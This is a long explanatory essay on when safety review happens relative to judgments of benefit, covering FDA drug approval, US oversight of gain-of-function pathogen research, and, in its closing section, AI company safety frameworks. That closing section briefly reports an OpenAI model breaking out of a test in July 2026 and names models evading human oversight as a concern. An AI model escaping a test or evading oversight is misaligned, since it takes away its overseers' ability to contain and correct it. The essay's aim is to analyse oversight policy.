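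Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work in patients. Phase 3 trials measure benefit and harm together in hundreds or thousands of patients. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the FDA has traditionally expected at least two adequate, well-controlled trials before approval. The agency then weighs benefit against risk in one decision, sometimes after an advisory panel votes.

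Unlike the hospital with its triage tool, a drug company can't start testing for benefit in people until it has toxicity results.

### Safety in 1938, efficacy in 1962

American law required proof that a drug was safe 24 years before it required proof that the drug worked. In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, the company could sell the drug.

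The United States did not require proof that a drug worked until the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. The amendments responded to a scandal about harm, in which the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to clear it in the United States because she was not satisfied with the safety evidence. The 1938 law had therefore kept thalidomide off the American market, but it had done much less to control the drug's use before approval, when the company gave it to about 20,000 Americans through doctors who were supposedly testing it. The FDA later linked 17 American births with defects to the drug, including some where the mother had obtained it abroad. The 1962 law and the rules that followed also tightened control of human trials.

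Congress also had the FDA review the effectiveness of the drugs it had cleared for safety alone. By 1984 the agency had classified about 3,400 products and judged roughly 1,050 of them ineffective. Testing only for safety had let these drugs reach patients. Some of them probably did harm, since a patient who takes an ineffective drug may go without an effective one.

### What 1,500 people can reveal

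ICH E1, an international guideline that regulators and drug companies agreed on in 1994, sets out how many people should take a drug before approval if it is intended for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. The total should be about 1,500, including 300 to 600 people who take the drug for six months and at least 100 who take it for a year.

The rule of three shows which harms could go undetected with those numbers. Suppose a drug seriously harms a share *p* of the people who take it. The chance that none of *n* people is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none is harmed, the highest reasonably plausible value of *p* is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

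With no cases in 1,500 people, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. If a million people later took the drug, that rate would mean 2,000 injuries. For harms that take a year to appear, only the 100 long-term users count, and the rate could be as high as 3 in 100. The guideline states that testing before approval is not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm, a company would need to test about 30,000 people.

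The rule also assumes that anyone who sees a case will recognise that the drug caused it. That is reasonable for a rare kind of liver failure, but not for heart attacks, which people also have without the drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on the drug and 0.78 on placebo. Researchers would need to follow about 3,400 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

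Most drugs are never tested in as many as 1,500 people. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade group, studied drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. At the success rates it found, 52 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach Phase 2, 15 reach Phase 3 and 8 win approval. The table combines those rates with invented but fairly typical trial sizes.

| Last phase completed | Drugs entering that phase | People who have taken each drug by its end | Harm rate still plausible if nobody was harmed |
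|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 in 17 |
| Phase 2 | 52 | 200 | 1 in 67 |
| Phase 3 | 15 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |

On these figures, about 32,000 people take one of the 100 drugs, and 70% of them take one of the 15 that looked good enough for Phase 3. This is sensible, since nobody should expose 1,500 people to a drug that has already failed to help 150. But it means researchers know least about the side effects of the drugs they abandon, which matters if they want to use those drugs to predict the dangers of similar ones.

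### Which drugs get a faster route

Since the late 1980s the FDA has run several programmes that pick out promising drugs before the final review.

| Programme | What qualifies a drug | What the drug gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | A serious condition and an unmet need | More contact with the FDA during development |
| Priority review | A likely advance over existing treatment | A six-month review target instead of ten |
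| Accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate, a measurement that should predict real benefit | Approval before anyone has confirmed that benefit |
| Breakthrough therapy | Early clinical evidence of a large improvement | Intensive guidance from senior FDA staff |

In medicine, these programmes come closest to giving safety reviewers a verdict on benefit before they begin. If knowing the verdict makes reviewers lenient, more harms should come to light after approval, but the same should happen if the trials were shorter or smaller, whatever the reviewers' attitude.

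The best-known comparison, by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim, drew on 382 drugs that the FDA approved between 1997 and 2016. They matched 96 expedited drugs with 96 others in the same therapeutic class approved within three years of them, and counted changes to the safety sections of each label. The expedited drugs had 0.94 changes a year and the others 0.68, a difference of 38% that Brennan (2017) reported in *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds*. For the two most serious kinds of change, boxed warnings and statements of who must not take the drug, the rate was 48% higher. The plausible range for that figure was wide, from 7% to 106%, as Doshi (2017) points out in *Speed vs safety in the FDA’s new drug approvals*.

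A label change records the discovery of a harm, and Brennan quotes the three researchers' warning that their count does not show how much each change mattered to patients. Adding one more heart risk to a warning that already mentions the heart may change nothing, but a first warning about psychiatric effects could change who takes the drug. Still, fewer than 5% of the changes to boxed warnings described a lower risk.

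Doshi, then an editor at *The BMJ*, doubts that closer monitoring explains why regulators find more safety problems with expedited drugs, because priority review doesn't require any extra monitoring after approval. His argument is good for priority review but weaker for accelerated approval, where companies have to run further trials to confirm the benefit and so have more chances to notice side effects.

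The patients are different too. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that more than 80% of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. People with advanced cancer are very ill and often take toxic drugs in combination, so doctors will see more adverse events whichever approval route the drug took. Matching by therapeutic class, as Mostaghim and colleagues did, removes some of this problem, but not the difference between a new kind of cancer drug for dying patients and another version of an old one.

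### Deadlines and difficult drugs

Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. After adjustment, these events were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval as among others, 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, and less than half as frequent among drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days (Healio, 2017).

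The last result is hard to explain if speed alone causes mistakes. Reviewers probably finish quickly when a drug raises few questions and use all their time when it raises many. Drugs approved just before a deadline would then have more problems later because they were doubtful from the start.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before the FDA's deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare. According to Doshi, the FDA responded with its own analysis, in which it said the higher rate of withdrawals "could easily represent a chance finding". He calls that analysis irreproducible and asks the agency to repeat it with newer data.

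Doubtful drugs and hurried reviewers could both contribute to this pattern. A deadline can affect the order of tests by acting as a commitment. If missing it is embarrassing and costly, a reviewer with an unresolved worry has a reason to approve the drug and ask for more data afterwards.

### Newer comparisons

In *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, Zhu and Liu (2022) separated the expedited review programmes more carefully than earlier researchers had. They followed all 338 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2017, for a median of nearly eight years. More than half had gone through at least one expedited programme. Later safety events affected 93% of the drugs, but most were ordinary label changes. Only 82 drugs had a serious event, such as a new boxed warning or a withdrawal.

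Drugs in a single programme had their first safety event at a rate 37% lower than drugs in none. Drugs in three or four programmes had their first serious event at about four times the rate for drugs in none, but because there were only 44 such drugs, the true figure could plausibly be between 1.7 and 10 times. These estimates allow for the type of disease, the length of the review and whether the drug was for a rare condition.

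The most useful group here is the 55 drugs that had priority review and no other expedited programme. Officials had judged these drugs a likely advance and promised a faster decision, but still required the usual evidence. If a favourable verdict alone made reviewers careless, these drugs should have had more safety problems. Zhu and Liu found that they had a 40% lower rate of first safety events than drugs with no expedited programme. The rate of first serious events was 37% higher, but the plausible range ran from a third lower to almost three times as high. So this comparison gives no clear sign of leniency, but it can't rule out a fairly large effect on serious harms.

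Other work also suggests, with some exceptions, that thin evidence is the main problem. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* reports a study in which accelerated approval was the only expedited programme associated with more safety changes. It is also the programme that most directly lets companies finish with less evidence of benefit. Yet in the same study, drugs tested on fewer people before approval did not generally have more safety events afterwards. This may be because drugs for rare diseases have both small trials and few users, so some of their side effects are never discovered. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found no safety withdrawals among 214 rare-disease drugs, although 84% had been through an expedited programme.

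*Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compares early and updated reports of the same randomised cancer trials, which avoids the problem of comparing different drugs and patients. The early reports, which regulators rely on at approval, systematically underestimated how much more harm the new drugs did than the treatments they were tested against. Some damage, for example to the heart, lungs or hormone glands, builds up too slowly for the first report to include it. Closer monitoring of favoured drugs can't explain the underestimate, because both reports come from the same trial. However, the finding concerns the length of follow-up and would hold even if nobody had called the drugs promising.

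Selecting drugs for outstanding early results also inflates estimates of their benefit. Suppose 100 drugs each help exactly 30% of patients, and researchers test each one on 40 people. By luck alone, the ten drugs with the best results will appear to help a little over 40%. If those ten get breakthrough status and a short path to approval, reviewers may weigh their harms against an inflated benefit, even if they are not at all lenient about risk. A second trial is worth running because it usually corrects this error.

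### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA began to favour some companies more openly. Its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* offers selected companies a decision in one to two months. To qualify, a product has to serve one of five national priorities: responding to a health crisis, innovative treatment, unmet medical need, American manufacturing or affordability. A company can therefore win a voucher because of where it makes a drug or how much it charges. BioCentury's *Makary’s priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* noted that the criteria did not directly concern benefit to patients.

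The formal standards for approval stayed the same. According to the FDA, the usual review teams reach their own recommendations, discuss them with a council of senior officials, and leave the decision to the relevant centre within the agency. But Reuters reported in January 2026 that the Trump administration chose the drugs and a panel of high-ranking officials decided whether to approve them. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* cites an Associated Press report in which unnamed officials said reviewers had been told they could skip important steps.

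Reviewers nevertheless delayed some of the favoured drugs. Reuters saw internal documents showing that the FDA had postponed a decision on wider use of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month because of reports of serious side effects, including a death that the agency considered treatment-related. It had also postponed a decision on bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, because of concerns about the trial data and possible abuse. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called this willingness to pause "a very good sign", but she remained worried about political influence.

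Bitopertin's voucher seemed to imply that the agency would find the drug beneficial, but the agency later declined to approve it for lack of proven benefit, not because of harm. Tablets & Capsules' *FDA Issues CRL for Disc Rare Disease Drug, Despite National Priority Voucher* explains that the drug lowered the toxic substance behind the disease, but the trials had not linked the size of that drop to patients' symptoms.

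Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo is a clearer example of a very fast approval that left safety questions for later. The FDA approved it on 1 April 2026, 50 days after filing and 294 days before the ordinary deadline. On the same day, the agency told Lilly to provide more data on heart problems and liver injury. In the approval letter, quoted in BioSpace's *Lilly’s new obesity pill linked to ‘serious’ safety signals*, the FDA wrote that "only a clinical trial" would be enough to assess these risks. Lilly was already running one in people with diabetes. BioPharma Dive reported that the trial was due to finish in April, with a report to the FDA in July.

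On the ordinary timetable, reviewers could have read that report before they decided. Instead, patients began taking the pill first. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the trial found no sign of liver damage and, by the trial's standard, no more heart risk than with insulin. Lilly described the request as normal for a new medicine. A Jefferies analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive attributes the timing to which use was approved first. Earlier drugs of this type won approval for diabetes first, which requires long heart and liver studies. Foundayo was approved for obesity first, so the same studies arrived after approval.

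*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months early. Nine were still waiting. Reuters had reported that the agency had shelved the programme after its founder, Commissioner Marty Makary, left in May, and that career scientists were again managing the timelines, but the health department said the pilot was continuing. Critics quoted in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) objected to the role of political appointees, the lack of transparency and the short timelines. Lynch thought many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes anyway.

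It is much too early to judge whether the approved drugs are safe. The first approval came in December 2025, and *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a study in which only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's launch. Even if none of the 12 drugs ever had a serious problem, the true rate of such problems under this kind of review could still be as high as 22%. (The rule of three would give 25%, but it is only accurate for larger numbers.)

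### What happens to the results of failed drugs

Developers usually learn something about toxicity from a drug that fails, but other researchers often never see those findings. Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) traced 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Of these, 344 failed, 57% of them for lack of efficacy and 17% for safety reasons. The researchers found trial results in peer-reviewed journals for only 40% of the failures. Hakala, Kimmelman and colleagues (2015) found that about 37% of registered trials of drugs that stalled in development had been published, compared with 75% for drugs that reached the market. More than 20,000 people had taken part in the unpublished trials of stalled drugs.

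Lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, shows why it can be dangerous to leave a dropped drug's possible harms unexamined. In 1980 British researchers gave either lorcainide or a placebo to 95 people who had had heart attacks. Nine people on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers thought this was probably chance, and the company dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, so nobody published the trial until 1993. Meanwhile doctors were prescribing similar drugs to many heart patients. In 1989 a large American trial of two of them, encainide and flecainide, found that 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

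One small trial might not have changed what doctors did, but it would have given them a reason to run the large trial sooner. The lorcainide researchers had done a safety test and found a warning sign, which was lost because a company decided, for reasons unrelated to safety, that the drug was not worth selling.

For years American law reinforced the same pattern. In 2007 Congress required companies to post trial results in a public registry, but at first only for approved products. Rules that took effect in 2017 extended the requirement to unapproved drugs but still exempt Phase 1 trials, where the development of many drugs ends.

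Animal data are even harder to find. AstraZeneca reviewed its own projects from 2005 to 2010 and found that 82% of those closed before human testing were closed for safety reasons. Companies have little incentive to publish such failures, and the FDA generally keeps the toxicity files it receives confidential. A second company can therefore poison more animals, or human volunteers, with a compound much like one a competitor has already abandoned.

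Between 2010 and 2016, a European project called eTOX pooled old toxicity reports from 13 drug companies, many of them on drugs that never reached the market. The database covers about 8,000 animal studies of nearly 2,000 compounds. A chemist with a new molecule can look up how similar structures affected the liver or kidneys, and researchers have used the data to build models that predict toxicity. A successor, eTRANSAFE, worked on linking animal results with side effects in people. The companies chose what to contribute and kept some chemical structures secret, so the database isn't a random sample of failures. But it shows that competitors can share safety results from rejected candidates without giving away everything of commercial value.

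### What delay costs patients

Every extra safety test takes time, and people a good drug would have helped may die waiting. AIDS activists made this argument outside the FDA's headquarters in the late 1980s. Doshi describes a protester whose shirt asked friends to leave his body on the agency's steps if he died. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The leukaemia drug Gleevec, which turned a usually fatal cancer into one that many patients live with for decades, took only two and a half months to review, according to RAPS's *Studies Raise New Concerns*.

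Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under that reform had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To set an extreme upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the reform all the harm from drugs that were submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, which came to 56,000 years of life lost. This figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, but that harm would have to be large to reverse the result.

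How much delay is worthwhile depends on what regulators are likely to learn from it. Suppose the FDA is considering ten drugs. Nine would each save 300 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed. If the FDA studies all ten for another six months, 1,350 patients who needed the nine good drugs will die. The delay saves lives overall only if the extra study has at least a 68% chance of catching the bad drug. Another large trial might have that chance, but rereading the same file for six months probably would not.

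Patients also differ in how much risk they should accept. Doshi cites a 2016 poll in which 58% of American adults opposed changing drug standards to speed up approvals and 38% were in favour. Most people in such a poll are not terminally ill. Someone with months to live and no other treatment can reasonably take a drug with a 1-in-50 chance of killing them, but that risk would be unacceptable in a hay fever pill. This is a strong argument for letting a drug's expected benefit affect how much safety evidence regulators demand, but it doesn't support a shorter review for a drug whose main attraction is that the company makes it in the United States.

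The history of Mylotarg, another leukaemia drug, includes both kinds of loss. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2000. Pfizer withdrew it in 2010, after a larger trial found more early deaths and no gain in survival. Other researchers then showed that smaller, divided doses helped some patients, and the FDA approved it again in 2017. For ten years some patients took a dose that was too dangerous, and for the next seven most American patients could not get a drug that might have helped them. A longer review in 2000 would not have prevented either loss unless someone had used the time to test other doses.

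## What happened when pathogen research was reviewed for risk only after it was judged worthwhile?

From December 2017, US health officials reviewed an experiment's pandemic risk only if a federal agency was already considering funding it. Over the next seven and a half years, NIH sent them four proposals. The two best-known disputed projects missed the review for reasons other than rejection on merit. NIH itself judged that one fell outside a narrow definition, and the university behind the other said it had used its own money. Rejected proposals may also have caused problems, but nobody was in a position to notice.

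### From the ferret experiments to the P3CO framework

In 2012 two research teams published experiments that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. H5N1 can kill people but doesn't pass easily between them. Scientists learned from the results which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, but the results could also have helped someone make a pandemic virus. The experiments were a kind of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait.

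In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 projects that included such experiments. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted the "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO) framework.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to be both highly transmissible, spreading widely and uncontrollably among people, and highly virulent, causing significant illness or death. An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, did not count viruses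 found in nature as enhanced, however dangerous they were. It also exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and work to develop and produce vaccines.

### Who decided what reached the review

Nearly all the relevant proposals went to NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases. An outside scientist's proposal passed through these steps.

| Question | Who answered it |
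|---|---|
| Is the science good? | Peer reviewers, in a process run by NIH |
| Might we fund it? | NIAID |
| Could it involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen? | A NIAID programme officer |
| Should the department review it? | A NIAID committee |
| Do the benefits justify the risks? | A group of health department officials |
| Will we fund it, and on what terms? | NIAID |

NIAID, the funder, therefore controlled every step between the application and the department's review. The department's group could review only the proposals that NIAID referred to it, and its recommendations were not binding.

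Proposals did get some safety review before they reached the department's group. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the scientist's own institution had to approve a proposal before the agency reviewed it, and NIH's peer reviewers were told to flag biological hazards. They mostly checked whether the laboratory had the training, procedures and containment to handle the material safely. They could also advise NIH to refuse a project that might endanger the public. But only the department's group had to consider whether the benefits to society justified the risk of a pandemic, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

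Reviewing risk only after merit resembles NIH's just-in-time rule for ethics review, and it suits ordinary grants. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, point out that when NIH picks the wrong ordinary grant, it loses the better research it could have funded, but members of the public could die if it picks the wrong pandemic virus experiment.

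### What became of the four proposals

By September 2022 NIH had referred three proposals, all involving influenza. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and then paused. The department reviewed and approved them in 2018, and NIH added reporting requirements that the group had recommended. NIH had judged these projects worthwhile and started funding them about five years before this review.

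The group judged the third proposal acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the scientists switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. By July 2025, a fourth proposal had been referred. Of the four, three went ahead after changes and one was not funded by NIH.

Four cases are too few to show whether the group was more lenient because it knew that a project had passed peer review, but the changes suggest that it did not approve projects automatically. The count also misses some of the framework's effect. A scientist whose proposal worried NIAID's committee could remove the risky experiment instead of going to the department, and the record of formal reviews would not include that change.

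Outsiders couldn't judge the quality of the reviews because the department did not publish the group's membership or explain how it applied its criteria. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats and that proposals contained confidential ideas. Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted the government to publish its assessment of risks and benefits before funding such an experiment, and wanted most reviewers to come from outside the funding agency and its parent and sister agencies.

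### Two disputed projects that never got there

EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, used NIH money to study whether SARS-like coronaviruses in bats might spread to people. NIH first funded the work in 2014, before the framework existed. NIH officials later told GAO that the work fell outside the framework. They said that these bat viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens, because nobody had shown that they infected humans, and that NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people.

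NIH had seen some risk, though. After EcoHealth reported making chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different viruses, NIH added a grant condition requiring it to stop work on any chimera that grew faster than a set limit. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one chimera had become sicker than mice infected with the original bat virus, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth denied breaking the reporting rule. NIH also said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.

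The other dispute began in October 2022, when scientists at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid COVID-19 virus. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which attaches to cells, onto an early strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all of them. Whether this was an enhancement depends on which of the two original viruses the hybrid is compared with. The university said that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved them. A NIAID official said that the university's grant applications had not described the experiments.

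A separate federal programme regulates laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens, whoever pays for the research. It did not cover the Boston hybrid either. In 2021 officials had added hybrids of the original SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus to the list, but this one combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

### Merit, definitions or the funder?

EcoHealth's project passed merit review, and NIH funded it. Reviewing every proposal for pandemic risk before peer review would have made no difference if officials had applied the same definition in the same way. According to Boston University, no federal funding decision was made about its experiment. If that is correct, the order of the reviews could not have affected it.

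The definition clearly affected how many projects were covered. The 2014 pause applied to experiments expected to make certain viruses either more transmissible or more harmful, and it affected 21 projects. The framework required a pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and it produced only four referrals in more than seven years. This comparison is rough, because some of the 21 projects got exemptions or ended, and scientists may have avoided proposing such work.

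In January 2023 the government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB (2023), criticised that double requirement in a draft report. The board warned that too much emphasis on it "could result in overlooking some research", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. It wanted to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent. This change is reasonable because a virus that kills fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects can still kill millions.

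The board also proposed ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Virologists objected in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* that even a fast review would slow the tracking of new variants and the yearly update of flu vaccines. Their objection is strongest during an outbreak, when a delay of weeks could lead to deaths, but it is a weaker reason to exempt a whole category of work permanently.

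The effect of NIH's control over referral is harder to measure, because the definition left so much to judgement. The framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but did not specify how likely that had to be. One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Health department officials agreed that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had written extra guidance for its own staff.

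Under that guidance, staff were to refer doubtful cases, which counts against the idea that NIAID was trying to avoid reviews. GAO criticized the framework for unclear referral standards and secrecy, but not for lack of independence, and noted that NIH used internal committees to make these decisions. Still, the EcoHealth case shows how much discretion NIH had. It considered the chimeras risky enough for a stop-work condition but did not think the project qualified for the department's review. An independent group might have reached the same conclusion under the same definition, but NIH was judging a project it had chosen to fund.

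Oversight was even weaker at NIH's own laboratories. Until September 2022, nearly five years after the framework began, NIH's internal policy did not require the committee that checked in-house projects for dual-use risks to look for enhanced pandemic pathogens.

No project is known to have missed risk review because peer reviewers scored it poorly. This is weak evidence that none did, because nobody examines rejected proposals. Disputes start when scientists publish results or journalists obtain grant documents. A rejected proposal has no results, and if a private backer later paid for the work, the government might never hear of it. GAO found that the health department had no list of private laboratories doing such research, except those that held a regulated pathogen. White House officials couldn't say how much of the research was privately funded. They had aimed the policy at federally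 funded research because they believed the government paid for most of this work.

Some outside critics wanted to replace the framework with a national policy that covered all relevant research, whoever paid for it, under a new agency for biological risk. That policy would have covered the Boston case and rejected proposals that found other funding. The advisory board also wanted oversight to continue throughout a project, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). An experiment can turn out to be more dangerous than reviewers expected when they approved it.

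This evidence does not show that a missed review caused an outbreak. In its 2026 report, GAO found no source that identified an illness or outbreak as definitely resulting from such research. Of the eight experts it interviewed, one believed beyond a reasonable doubt that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several plausible explanations.

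### Would reviewing rejected proposals waste experts' time?

Reviewing proposals for risk only after they were judged worthwhile saved experts very little time, because the framework covered such a narrow category of research. Saving time is the obvious reason for that order, and NIH gave it for its ethics rule, arguing that experts shouldn't spend time on studies that may never happen. NIH funds roughly one application in five. If proposals involving enhanced pathogens did about as well as others, four referrals would imply about 20 proposals, 16 of them rejected. Reviewing all 20 would have meant fewer than three reviews a year.

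If a tenth of the 16 rejected projects went ahead with other money, the department would have had to do about ten extra reviews for each project that otherwise escaped review. That seems a good use of time if the worst outcome is a pandemic. However, the one-in-ten figure is invented, and some rejected scientists improve their proposals and apply to NIH again, so a promising revision still reaches the review.

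The defence is much stronger if the definition is broad. NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by an older policy on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse. Most would not need the department's full attention, but someone would have to sort through them and the proposals NIH rejected.

A federal review of a rejected proposal would also have had little force. The department could advise NIH not to fund the work, but NIH had already decided not to. It could not forbid a foundation or company from funding it instead. Foreign funders could also support the work, and GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that few other G20 members had precautions for high-risk research comparable to those in US policy documents. The review would have helped only if the department had passed its concerns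 to someone who could act on them, such as the scientist's university.

A short risk assessment of every relevant proposal, followed by a full review of only those likely to get funding, avoids most of the work of reviewing them all in full. The university would learn about a project's dangers before anyone decided whether it was worth funding. American policy has since moved towards this arrangement.

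### What replaced the framework

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that combined the rules for pandemic pathogens and dual-use research. It required scientists to assess their own proposals when they applied, but the full federal review still came later. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains that the P3CO framework continued to apply until then.

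On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it. The order also led to the suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Even an excellent proposal in this category could not get funding, because risk now came before merit. NIH suspended such projects that June. GAO's 2023 recommendations for clearer referral standards and more openness were still not in place in December 2025.

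The U.S. government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sets up a review for research that might qualify.

| Rule | When someone first had to consider pandemic risk | When the full federal review happens |
|---|---|---|
| P3CO framework, 2017 | When the agency was considering funding | After the funder's referral |
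| 2024 policy | When the scientist applied | When the agency was considering funding |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Before any funding decision, through a suspension of the whole category | Not until a new policy was in place |
| July 2026 policy | Before the scientist applies | When the agency is considering funding |

Under the 2026 policy, every scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the work could be dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, the scientist and a committee at the institution analyse its risks and benefits before the scientist applies. They write a full assessment only if an agency is considering funding the project. A new review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. Benefits are still judged before the full risk review, but there is now at least a brief analysis of a rejected proposal's risks.

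The definition is also wider. It covers seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the work could seriously harm society. It no longer requires a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that prohibiting this research carries its own risks, because some of it helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

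Funders now have less control over which projects are referred. When they consider a potentially dangerous project, they must send the review body the scientists' statement about it, even if the statement says the project is not dangerous. Each year the body may check a random sample of up to a quarter of the statements that deny danger, which would give the government its first real evidence of how many risky projects scientists fail to identify. But the checks cover few of the projects that funders reject, and the body still only makes recommendations.

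The policy narrows the gap in oversight of privately funded research but does not close it. An institution that receives any federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the new definitions and submit an annual report of potentially dangerous projects funded from other sources. A laboratory with no federal money is only encouraged to do the same. Even if a university complies, its annual report could reach the government months after an experiment has finished.

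Much of this system was still new or unfinished in late 2026. Agencies had until mid-October to create the review body, until mid-November to give institutions guidance, and until mid-January 2027 to complete their own rules. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

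## Which AI systems reach a safety review, and at what stage?

At the largest AI companies, a model gets a full safety review if it scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities, if the company trained it with a very large amount of computing power, or if the company wants to release it. Most of these criteria don't screen for benefit first, because the abilities that make a model valuable often also make it dangerous. The biggest gap in the criteria is the weeks or months when staff use a new model before the public can. Companies began to cover that period in 2025 and 2026, but the laws still regulate it less strictly than release, and regulators can't easily find out which models a company is running.

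### What triggers a review at five companies

In April 2025 OpenAI set two capability levels that trigger safeguards in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The policy itself, the *Preparedness Framework*, applies the Critical rule "irrespective of deployment plans", so the rule also covers models that OpenAI keeps in-house.

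High is already a serious level, since it includes models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A group of senior safety staff examines the evidence at both levels and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders decide.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. An internal model that could help make a weapon but showed no sign of evading oversight might fall outside this document, though the Preparedness Framework would still apply.

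OpenAI added more review points after one of its models broke out of a test in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. OpenAI had also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

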